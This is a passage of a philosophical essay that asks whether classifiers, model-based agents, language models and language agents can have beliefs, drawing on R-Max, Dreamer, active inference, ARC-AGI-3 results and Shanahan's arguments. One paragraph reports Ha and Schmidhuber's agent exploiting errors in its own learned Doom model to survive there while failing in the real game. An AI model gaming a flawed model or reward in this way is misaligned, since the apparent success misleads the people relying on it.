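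The reading about justification is easier to defend, and it fits an argument about what belief attributions explain. But it would show only that we have no reason to say a classifier has beliefs, not that it has none.

In practice the gap is smaller than this suggests. The explorer can't see into the Watchers, but engineers can record every activation in a classifier, alter it and watch what changes. If they search carefully for a state that leads to inferences or questions, or that preserves corrections, and don't find one, that is evidence that the classifier has none. They might miss a state spread across many units, but if the network's weights are frozen and it starts afresh with each photograph, no question or correction can last from one photograph to the next.

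## Agents that learn a model of their world and test it by acting

Some machines, called model-based agents, learn how their world responds to their actions and use this to choose among them. Such an agent predicts what an action will do, takes the action, and compares the result with the prediction. It keeps the correction by revising its model, then plans again. The second technical reply to the argument is that such an agent already does everything premise 2 requires of a believer.

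Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, give a world model two parts: states of the environment that the agent can't observe directly, and a rule for how those states change, depending partly on what the agent does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose, so it needn't be detailed. But a classifier has nothing like a rule for how the environment's states change.

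### R-Max in a house with three rooms

R-Max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) is one of the simplest algorithms for learning a model of the world and testing it by acting. The agent keeps a table that records, for every action in every state, where the action leads and what reward it brings. At first the agent knows none of this, so the algorithm assumes that every action brings the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where all later rewards are also the highest possible. Once the agent has tried an action in a given state often enough, the algorithm replaces that entry with what the agent observed.

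Suppose a robot lives in a house with three rooms, and in each room it can wait or walk on. Walking takes it from the hall to the kitchen, from the kitchen to the cellar, and from the cellar back to the hall. Waiting earns 2 in the hall, 0 in the kitchen and 6 in the cellar, and walking always earns 0. The robot starts knowing only that no reward is higher than 10. It plans ten steps ahead and waits if two plans look equally good. Nothing is random, so the robot can learn what an action does in a room by trying it there once.

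| Step | Room | Action | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Next room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall | Wait | 10 | 2 | Hall |
| 2 | Hall | Walk | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 3 | Kitchen | Wait | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 4 | Kitchen | Walk | 10 | 0 | Cellar |
| 5 | Cellar | Wait | 10 | 6 | Cellar |
| 6 | Cellar | Walk | 10 | 0 | Hall |
| 7 | Hall | Walk | 0 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 8 | Kitchen | Walk | 0 | 0 | Cellar |
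| 9 onwards | Cellar | Wait | 6 | 6 | Cellar |

By step 6 the robot has found that waiting in the cellar would earn 60 over the next ten steps. But it has never walked out of the cellar, and the value in its table for doing so is 100, so it leaves. It earns nothing and ends up in the hall. Now it has tried everything. Waiting in the hall would earn 20 over ten steps, while going to the cellar and staying there would earn 48, so it goes back.

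The robot always follows the plan that looks best, and it treats untried options as the most promising, so it explores without a separate rule for doing so. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such an agent always either earns close to the best possible average reward or has a good chance of learning something new, and that the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of its world.

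If actions sometimes failed at random, one try would not be enough. In their proof, Brafman and Tennenholtz use a very cautious formula for the number of tries. With three rooms, ten-step plans, a top reward of 10 and an error margin of 1, it requires about 1.7 billion tries of each action. In practice, people who use R-Max pick a far smaller number.

The robot's table also separates facts about the house from the robot's goals, which DQN's values do not. Suppose the owner changes the table so that waiting in the kitchen earns 8. The robot, now in the cellar, can immediately work out that two walks followed by eight waits in the kitchen will earn 64, more than the 60 it would get by staying. It sets off without having to learn from any new errors. The entry for walking out of the hall still gives the kitchen as the destination. It used to help the robot reach the cellar, and now it helps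 the robot reach the kitchen. The entry stays the same when the goal changes, as a belief would, but DQN's value for fetching the key did not.

R-Max is less good at revising what it has learned. The algorithm fills in a row when the number of tries reaches the threshold and treats that row as known from then on. If somebody locked the cellar, the robot would keep walking into the door, predicting each time that it would reach the cellar and ending up in the kitchen. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume a world whose rules stay fixed, and a programmer could easily make the algorithm keep counting and updating its table. But the original version only fills in unknown rows, and Premise 2 also requires a believer to be able to give up something it took itself to know.

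They also assume that the agent always recognises which state it is in. A classifier could do this for the robot by labelling its camera pictures "hall", "kitchen" or "cellar". It would work exactly as it does when it sorts holiday photographs, but the robot would use the label as the starting point of a plan.

### Planning inside a learned neural model

A table with a row for every action in every state would be far too large if the states were video frames. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and his colleagues have been developing since 2019, use neural networks instead. One network compresses each frame into a short code. Another takes the current code and an action and predicts the next code and the reward. The training program then compares the predicted code with the code for the actual next frame and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

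The agent then practises inside its model. Starting from situations it has encountered in the real game, it imagines short sequences of actions, and training strengthens the choices that lead to high predicted rewards. Then it returns to the real game, collects new frames and repeats the process.

The third version, which Hafner's group published in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first system to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human players. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground, so the agent had to connect actions with results that came thousands of steps later.

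Dreamer simulates possible futures only during training. When it plays the game, it follows the policy it learned from those simulations. If the reward changes, it can still use its model of the game, but it has to train on new simulations before its behaviour changes. It therefore adapts more slowly than the robot with the table, but unlike DQN, it doesn't have to relearn how the game works.

Dreamer 4, another Dreamer agent from 2025, learned to get diamonds entirely from recorded play, without acting in the game during training. A driving system in Hu's *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2022) learned from recordings of expert driving. In one test, it got around a simulated roundabout while predicting the road ahead instead of seeing it. Both systems have expectations about what their actions will do, but neither learned them by acting. New images can still correct such a system's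 estimate of where it is, but if engineers freeze its weights, failures won't change its model of how cars or pickaxes work.

### Rewards for finding out

R-Max explores because it overrates whatever it hasn't tried. Other agents are rewarded for gaining information for its own sake. The simplest version rewards an agent whenever its predictions are wrong, which sends it towards things it doesn't yet understand, but also towards things nobody could predict. An agent that comes across a television showing random static may stay in front of it indefinitely, because it can never predict the next frame.

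In 2020 Ramanan Sekar and colleagues described Plan2Explore, an agent that avoids this trap. It trains several predictors and earns a reward for reaching situations where their predictions disagree. After a while, all the predictors treat the static as equally unpredictable, so they agree about it, but they may still disagree about what is behind a door the agent has never opened. Disagreement is a rough measure of expected information gain, used here to choose actions rather than which labels to request.

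Plan2Explore can explore without a task, building a model of its world as it goes. When the researchers later gave it a task, it could learn the task inside that model, with little or no further experience. It could therefore use its information for purposes that nobody had specified when it gathered it. People's beliefs are useful in much the same way. Someone who notices a hardware shop on a walk may remember it months later, when a tap breaks.

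### Active inference

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience with the work of Karl Friston, scores each plan both by what it is likely to achieve and by what it is likely to reveal. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, describe an agent of this kind as having three components. A forward model predicts how the world will change if the agent takes a given action. An observation model predicts what the agent would sense in each state of the world. A preference prior gives high probability to the results that the agent prefers. The agent calculates a quantity called expected free energy for each plan and tends to choose a plan for which it is low. A common way of writing it is:

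G(π) = −E[log₂ P(*o*)] − E[D(Q(*s* | *o*, π) ‖ Q(*s* | π))]

Here π is the plan, *o* is something the agent might observe if it followed the plan, and *s* is the state of the world that it can't observe directly. Q stands for the agent's probabilities, and E is the average over the observations it expects. P(*o*) is how strongly the agent prefers an observation, so the first term is high if the plan is likely to turn out badly. D measures how far an observation would shift the agent's probabilities for the hidden state. The second term subtracts the information the agent expects to gain, so a plan that would teach it a lot gets a lower score.

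Suppose a robot prefers warm rooms, and its preference prior gives 0.8 to finding a room warm and 0.2 to finding it cold. It can go to the study, which is warm on 70% of days at random, or to the attic, where it has never been. The attic is either always warm or always cold, and the robot's model gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Room | Chance of warm | First term | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
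|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Attic | 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

The robot tries the attic, although the study is more likely to be warm. If the attic is warm, its score for the next visit is 0.32. The robot has nothing left to learn there, but lower scores are better, and the study's is 0.92. If the attic is cold, its score is 2.32, and the robot goes to the study from then on.

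Beliefs and preferences have different roles in active inference, though they may seem alike because the theory writes both as probabilities. If the attic turns out to be cold, the robot changes its prediction about the attic but still prefers warmth. If a designer reversed the preference, the robot would make the same predictions and choose different rooms. Both beliefs and preferences enter into the theory's special meaning of "surprise", which, as Murray-Smith and colleagues note, covers only what is both unexpected and undesirable.

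A more serious concern is the theory's scope, which according to Murray-Smith and colleagues extends from single-celled organisms moving towards chemicals to human psychology. If researchers can describe a bacterium in these terms, fitting the description is little evidence that a system has beliefs, for the reason shown by McGregor and colleagues' result. An agent built with a separate forward model is a better candidate, because engineers can alter that model, leave the preferences alone, and see whether the agent's plans change as they should.

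### A theorem about general agents

All these agents have a model of their world because somebody designed them to learn one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need such a model, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world, whatever its design.

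The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where any state can be reached from any other. It has at least two actions, always observes its current state, and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps in a fixed order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

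Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate *P* with an error of at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals with 101 steps, and about 0.007 for one that can handle 10,001.

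The proof works by offering the agent bets in the form of goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3, but we don't know this. We ask an ideal agent to pull the lever ten times and get the gate to open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The agent's first action has to show which goal it has chosen. When *r* is 2, it should choose "more than 2", which has a probability of 0.62. When *r* is 3, it should choose "at most 3", which has a probability of 0.65. From this switch, we learn that the gate opens between about 26% and 35% of the time. Longer series of pulls would narrow the range.

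Bennett's point is that an interpreter who can adjust both beliefs and desires can explain any behaviour. Richens and colleagues remove that freedom by choosing the goals themselves, so the agent's actions are evidence only of what it has learned about its world. They contrast their result with older theorems, which let us attribute beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough. Those theorems might allow us to attribute a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. Their own method recovers the environment's actual probabilities, which we could not learn from a random agent's choices.

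They also tested the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. In a random world with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and more so for agents that could handle longer goals.

The theorem gives a good reason to attribute something like beliefs to very general agents. If one body of information lets an agent pursue thousands of different goals, describing what the agent has learned about its world explains much more than listing its responses. But Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The theorem holds for any internal design, including an enormous table of stored responses like Block's,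 so it establishes a stable pattern of behaviour but not a single inner item that produces the pattern.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see everything. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the case Cifuentes uses for the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start, then moves at random until it succeeds, and may never detect that it has succeeded. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The extended theorem is a weaker basis for attributing beliefs than the original, because the information the proof relies on may affect only one of the agent's decisions.

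None of this applies to a pure classifier. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without a model of its world. It only needs to know which action is best now. Nobody can infer from its choices how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another. A classifier needs even less, since its labels have no effect on what comes next and nobody can give it a new goal. It might still contain a model, but its accuracy is not evidence that it does.

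### Games without instructions

Since March 2026, researchers have had a demanding test of the whole loop. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple video games that come with no instructions and no stated objective. A player has to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. An AI system receives each game as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and chooses from a short list of actions. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline for people new to the game.

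Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score for a leading AI model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with another harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results that the foundation behind the test released in December:

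| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. The standard one carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the other preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard harness, a model that works out what a blue square does but doesn't write it down may have to work it out again, like the man with amnesia who keeps learning that his sister has moved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model on the official scoreboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels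 when it could keep its reasoning.

Constantin (2026) concludes from the gap between Astra's two scores that the higher one came from the harness, not the model. This matters for comparing models, but it matters less for the question of belief, because here too the candidate for having beliefs can be the whole system, including its memory.

There is also more direct evidence that these systems form and test hypotheses. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it can't have relied on blind trial and error.

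Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes the hypotheses explicit by having a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, revise it, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the 25 public games. Those games are the easier ones, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result. On the same games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on its own, and a version of Schema that used GPT-5.6 scored 95.35%.

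It is harder to say what the written-out hypotheses contribute. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that the competing systems also differ in their models, prompts, memory and planning, so their final scores can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Astra achieved a nearly perfect score without Schema.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), a similar agent solved some games well and failed almost completely at others, possibly because it settled on a wrong model too early and kept building on it. Suggested remedies include tracking rival hypotheses and choosing actions that could prove the current one false. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that uses a formal measure of information to choose what to explore, and reports that this greatly improves the performance of a comparatively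 weak language model. People also often get attached to a theory too soon. A system can make this mistake only if it has a theory, so a classifier that repeatedly labels a husky a wolf isn't being stubborn.

### Whether the loop is enough for belief

A well-known hazard of planning with a learned model is that the agent may exploit the model's errors. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside its own learned model of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. With the model at its least random setting, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 of 2,100 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, while an agent moving at random survived for 210 in the real game. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, the trick stopped working reliably, and the trained agent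 survived for an average of 1,092 steps in the real game.

The agent's movements made perfect sense given what its model predicted, even though they didn't suit the real game, so its failure need not mean that it had no real grasp of its world. We explain people's mistakes in the same way when we say that they had a false belief. If a man waits at a bus stop on a day when there are no buses, we suppose that he thinks a bus is coming. The case for saying that Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had beliefs is weaker because its model was frozen by the time it played the real game, so it learned nothing from dying there. A Dreamer agent that made the same mistake would collect frames of the monsters shooting and train its model on them.

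The R-Max robot's exploration is also doubtful evidence of curiosity. The robot leaves the cellar at step 6 because, according to its table, it can expect to earn 10. That reward is fictional, and if the designer had set it to 0, the robot would have waited in the hall forever, earning 2 a step, though it would have been just as ignorant of what lay beyond. It also tries every action the same number of times, even if the first hundred results are identical.

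A fixed bonus like this is a poor substitute for a question, but that is a flaw in R-Max, not in the loop. The robot that prefers warm rooms visits the attic because there is something specific it doesn't know, and the attraction disappears once it finds out. This is close to what Carruthers means by curiosity.

I find the size of the agent's world a more persuasive objection.

The robot with the table can use the entry for the hall in several plans, so that entry meets premise 1 to a small degree, but every plan consists only of waiting and walking. Bennett's "so-so" seems about right for this robot. The systems that play ARC-AGI-3 do much better, because each one works out the rules of many different games. Yet *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* describes those games as far simpler than the real world, since nothing in them happens by chance and everything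 moves in discrete steps. What a system learns about the blue squares in one game may also be useless anywhere else.

Animals set a higher standard. Pezzulo and colleagues describe how rats use an internal map to work out where they are and plan routes. Parts of the same brain system also become active when a rat has to hold down a lever until a rising sound reaches the right pitch. A rat that knows where the water is can approach it by a new route when the old one is blocked, ignore it when not thirsty, and avoid the place if a cat is there.

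An artificial agent could do this without a rat's brain, but it would need a model that covers enough of its world for one piece of information to matter to many activities, and it would need to keep revising that model while it acts. Nothing in the loop prevents engineers from building such an agent. If a system learned where its charger was and used this to plan its day, answer its owner's questions and notice that somebody had moved the charger, it would satisfy both premises. It might well use a classifier to recognise the charger.

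## Language models: prediction from passive data, then action

A robot that finds its charger by driving around the house learns mostly from its own actions. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learns from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, and only later acts and receives the results as input. Language models are a good test of what "only classifies" means because they begin as classifiers, and developers then add the missing parts of a believer's role in stages.

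### Predicting the next word is classification

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2, from 2019, had 50,257). For any stretch of text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, so the text is the input and the vocabulary is the list of labels. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein use the example "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

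The training works as it does for pictures. If the model gives "Louisiana" a probability of 0.8 and that is the next word in the training text, the cross-entropy loss is 0.22. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. The text supplies the next word, so nobody has to label the examples. For this reason, researchers call this stage, pretraining, "self-supervised". Butlin considers it very similar to ordinary supervised learning. The feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the model's predictions don't affect which passage it receives next.

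Predicting these labels takes far more information than predicting AlexNet's did. To predict what follows "The square root of 1,764 is", a model must either calculate the answer or have memorised it. To predict what happened to ice cream left in a hot car, it needs some information about heat. But the model's output is still a set of scores over a list. A pretrained model that predicts one token at a time meets the definition of a pure classifier, so the argument implies that attributing beliefs to it explains nothing.

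### From one prediction to an agent

To produce a sentence, a program picks a token with a high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each output affects the next input, so the model and the program together are not a pure classifier. The system also gains a kind of memory, because everything it has written can influence what it writes later.

However, a language model receives its own words in the same form as everyone else's. Suppose a model is writing about an animal at the garden gate, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "fox" 0.4. The program draws at random in those proportions and gets "fox". At the next mention of the animal, the model might give "fox" 0.95 because it is now continuing a text about a fox, even though it has received no new evidence about the animal. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compare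 this failure to separate outputs from inputs to the delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

Writing out its reasoning before answering gives a model some protection against mistakes. It may write "fox", then write that the animal wore a collar, and change its answer. It can detect this conflict from the text alone.

After pretraining, developers usually also train the model by reward. In the method that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they prefer. This matters because Butlin denies that models with only pretraining are agents. He argues that a system can't choose a word for the sake of later words unless its outputs affected its inputs during training and it has a way to evaluate whole sequences.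 Rewarding complete answers seems to meet both conditions. For example, if writing down an intermediate sum makes the final answer more likely to be right, training will strengthen that habit.

It is less clear what counts as one output. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before choosing one, and Butlin treats the whole sentence as the output there. If a chatbot's whole answer is also a single output, rewarding it is more like a slot machine payout, because the answer doesn't affect which question comes next in training. On Butlin's account, systems trained this way are not generally agents.

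The case for agency is much clearer when a language model uses tools. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result comes back as new text or a new picture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a system released in 2026 that researches questions online, installs and tests software, and troubleshoots problems it sees on the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. When an installation fails, the system receives an error message it did not write, and its next command has to take that message into account.

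| System | What its output can change | What can correct it while in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicting one token | Nothing that it will see | Nothing |
| Model continuing its own text | Its next input | Conflicts within the text |
| Chatbot | What the user writes next | What the user tells it |
| Agent with tools | Files, programs and web pages | The results of its commands |

Developers normally freeze the weights of these systems before people use them, so a correction lasts only as long as the conversation unless the system keeps notes. For an agent with tools, one conversation may cover many hours of work.

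### Evidence from a shared world

The best-known case against attributing beliefs to language models is Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob could check his answer by looking at a map, asking someone or thinking it through, but BOT can't do any of these things.

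Shanahan also argues that the model inside BOT, which he calls the "bare-bones" model, has at most information about which words tend to follow which. Knowing that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing that "twinkle twinkle little" is true, because that phrase makes no claim. He accepts that the model contains knowledge, but in the way that an encyclopedia does.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a system is trained to achieve doesn't determine how it achieves it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and as a by-product people came to track the truth about many things. A network trained to predict words might likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. This reply is sound, and Othello-GPT's record of the board is a small example. But the reply only shows that a bare model could contain accurate representations.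 It leaves open whether they do enough to count as beliefs, which is the question the argument about classifiers raises.

Shanahan's other reason is harder to answer. He holds that a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. This requirement is very close to premise 2, and the bare model fails it for the same reason an image classifier does.

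Some readers took Shanahan to mean that no system built on a language model could ever have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects this reading and explains that he is asking when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks the word was originally used for situations where someone engages with the world, finds something out and then adjusts what they do and say. A simple chatbot asked whether the pot over there is full of water can't go and look. He is happy for people to say loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" they wrote some paper, but he wouldn't use the word in its full sense. The need for caution lessens as developers add vision, then tools, then control of a robot or a simulated body.

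His case has therefore weakened as the systems have changed. Astra can't walk over to a pot, but it can do a modest version of the same thing with documents and programs. If someone asks it whether a file is empty, it can open the file and look, and if the file is full, it can change its answer and its plan.

### Learning from data that someone else chose

Pezzulo and colleagues raise a different objection, about how these systems learned. They call training passive when other people select the data instead of the learner gathering it. Current AI systems learn mostly this way, with a much shorter period of interaction afterwards. They learn language first, and developers then attach vision and action to it. Children, by contrast, first learn how objects and people behave by interacting with them, and language builds on that knowledge.

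Suppose someone asks a robot to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. The robot needs to know where the cup is, whether it can reach it, how hard to grip it, what the speaker wants and what would happen if the cup broke. Pezzulo and colleagues doubt that text alone can supply all this knowledge. They think even very simple animals start from their own movements. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers held one in place and recorded its brain, the activity still went through distinct patterns for moving forward, reversing and turning. The worm seems to have a built-in model of what its body can do, and it needs that model long before it could use a detailed model of anything else.

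This is good evidence that animals and language models acquire information differently. It counts against language models having beliefs only if the difference limits what their states can do now. The swampman example suggested that a state's history should not matter in itself. If a system trained on text could use a piece of information to form expectations, investigate and act, attributing a belief to it would explain as much as it does for an animal that learned by moving around.

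Kulveit and colleagues also think that the difference is smaller than it looks. In their view, language models mostly fit the theory of active inference, since they too build a model by reducing the error in their predictions. The models also affect the world, because people publish their text, carry out the plans it contains, feed it into other software and pick up ideas from it. But the models of 2023 mostly had no way to perceive these effects. New training data might eventually record them, but developers trained a new model only about once a year.

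Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap by training models on earlier models' outputs, on conversations with users, or continuously during use. The slowest of these methods, training on earlier models' outputs, has little to do with belief. A new model that learns from web pages its predecessor influenced receives them as ordinary text to predict, so it is in the same position as the bank's retrained model. But when the result of a step returns within the same task, the system's next step can depend on it.

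They illustrate the value of fast feedback with a person whose only view of the world is a stream of pictures from dozens of security cameras. She could look for herself using a description of her hair colour, but it would be more effective to wave a hand and see who waves. Similarly, a language model that changes a line in a program and then sees one test fail can learn that its change caused the failure, which would be hard to learn from a log of someone else's changes.

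### Updating on what people say

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states, and they answer Shanahan's demand for updating more directly. They point out that many people are dogmatic and fail to update appropriately, yet nobody concludes that those people have no beliefs. This is a fair objection to the word "appropriately". But even dogmatic people revise countless everyday beliefs, such as where they left their keys, so their example doesn't show that something with no capacity to update could have beliefs.

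They then argue that ChatGPT does update. In their example, a user picks a marble at random from a bag of 1,000, of which 999 are large and red and one is small and blue. ChatGPT says it is 99.9% confident that the marble is red. When the user adds that the marble is small, ChatGPT lowers that confidence to 0% and concludes that the marble is very likely blue. ChatGPT could have been certain that it was blue, but it revised its answer in the right direction and for the right reason.

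The example resembles the classifier that takes two photographs as one input. The program gives the model the whole conversation on each run, so the network could work out the second answer from scratch without revising any state of its own. The system that includes the conversation is a better candidate for having revised something, because it keeps a record of the first answer, and the second answer explicitly lowers the earlier figure.

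Cappelen and Dever argue that being told about the marbles puts the model in contact with facts about them, though a critic might say that it has responded only to more text. A language model depends on what people write for contact with the world, much as people depend on their eyes and ears. Cappelen and Dever also deny that a believer must be able to check one kind of evidence against another, because further testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony. This seems right, since the paralysed woman could still believe that it was raining even if she could learn about the weather only from what visitors told her.

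Cappelen and Dever's account of how ChatGPT forms beliefs is less convincing. As a toy model, they suggest that it believes something because it is disposed to say it, and that this disposition comes from its training. On that account alone, an image classifier's disposition to return "dog" might be enough for a belief. Their main argument starts from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. They reason that answering a question requires understanding it, which requires knowledge, which requires beliefs. A sceptic who accepts the argument about classifiers would deny the first step for a system that merely returned a suitable label. The case for ChatGPT is better because its answer to one question can guide its answers to many others, as premise 1 requires.

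### Language agents and a Valentine's Day party

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which are stronger candidates for having beliefs than chatbots. A language agent combines a language model with files for observations, plans and goals. The paper's main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. A program adds a sentence to the agent's memory for each thing it observes. The language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can change if something unexpected happens.

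One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met the other residents, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little besides this goal unifies the agent's many conversations. They identify its beliefs with sentences in its memory, and conclude that it has beliefs and desires by the standards of interpretationists and of dispositionalists who don't require conscious experience.

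This agent comes much closer than a classifier to meeting Bennett's unity condition. If someone changed one sentence in its memory to put the party on the wrong evening, the agent could give guests the wrong date, plan its shopping for the wrong day and turn down another invitation for that evening. That one sentence would explain all three actions. If a guest corrected the agent and it replaced the sentence, the new sentence would explain its later actions in the same way. The agent would probably also have a belief* in Schwitzgebel's sense, which leaves out experience.

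Two reservations remain. Smallville is a small place where the agent receives every observation as a sentence, so what it learns there has few uses elsewhere. The model was also trained on many stories about people planning parties, and could produce some of the right behaviour by continuing a familiar story instead of using the agent's memories. An unfamiliar case could help distinguish the two. If an odd local rule required residents to bring their own chairs, an agent that used its memories would mention chairs in the invitations, whereas a familiar story would be unlikely to include them.

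### Whether passive data can teach active inquiry

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on learning from one's own movements. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when they put each pair in a small round room with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, while a system of bars carried the other in a gondola. Both saw much the same things, but only the first kitten could control what it saw by walking.

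Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a glass surface with a shallow drop beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side. Those that had ridden showed no such preference and did not stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they performed normally on both tests.

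The passive kittens had therefore seen plenty but had not learned to use what they saw to guide their movements. Being carried around may also have made them pay less attention. Richard Walk and his colleagues later found that kittens could learn to avoid the deep side without walking around if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. So the original experiment shows how much self-produced movement can help, but it is weaker evidence that such movement is necessary than people often suppose.

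Recordings of someone else's actions contain more information than a passenger's view of the surroundings. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, reports tests of whether a system could learn to experiment from such recordings alone. In one simple test, an agent could change some variables, see which others changed as a result, and then use what it learned to reach a goal. During training, it only imitated an expert that experimented first and then pursued the goal.

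Some causal links never appeared in the recordings. When the trained agents could act for themselves in new situations with those links, they discovered the links by experimenting and used them to reach the goal. They had learned a general way of finding things out. In a more complicated environment, agents could learn similar strategies if the training data also included explanations in words. A language model trained only to predict text could also learn such strategies from a prompt containing a few worked examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning.

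These results are a serious problem for the view that only active learners can inquire. They also explain why a language model might be better prepared than the passive kittens. The expert's recordings paired each action with its consequence, while the kitten in the gondola saw changes unrelated to its own attempts to move. Much internet text also pairs actions with consequences, such as laboratory reports, repair manuals and complaints about failed recipes.

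Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies than models trained only passively, and they cite evidence that active learning can be substantially more effective in people, animals and machines. Their agents had to be able to act when tested, regardless of how they had learned. A pure classifier trained on the same recordings could at most label the next action, and someone else would have to carry it out and show the classifier the result.

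Astra fits their expectation. OpenAI reports large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who finds the model better than its predecessors at exploring and solving unfamiliar environments. But since Astra had both kinds of training, we can't tell from its success how much of this ability came from text.

### Four standards for belief in a model

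These arguments all concern what a system does, but researchers can also look inside it for a state that works like a belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) gave two early reasons to expect one: talk of beliefs is useful for understanding how the models behave, and many strict definitions of belief would exclude real beliefs that people hold. The paper also reported a test of whether changing one of a model's beliefs correctly changes the others that follow from it.

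Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a state, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

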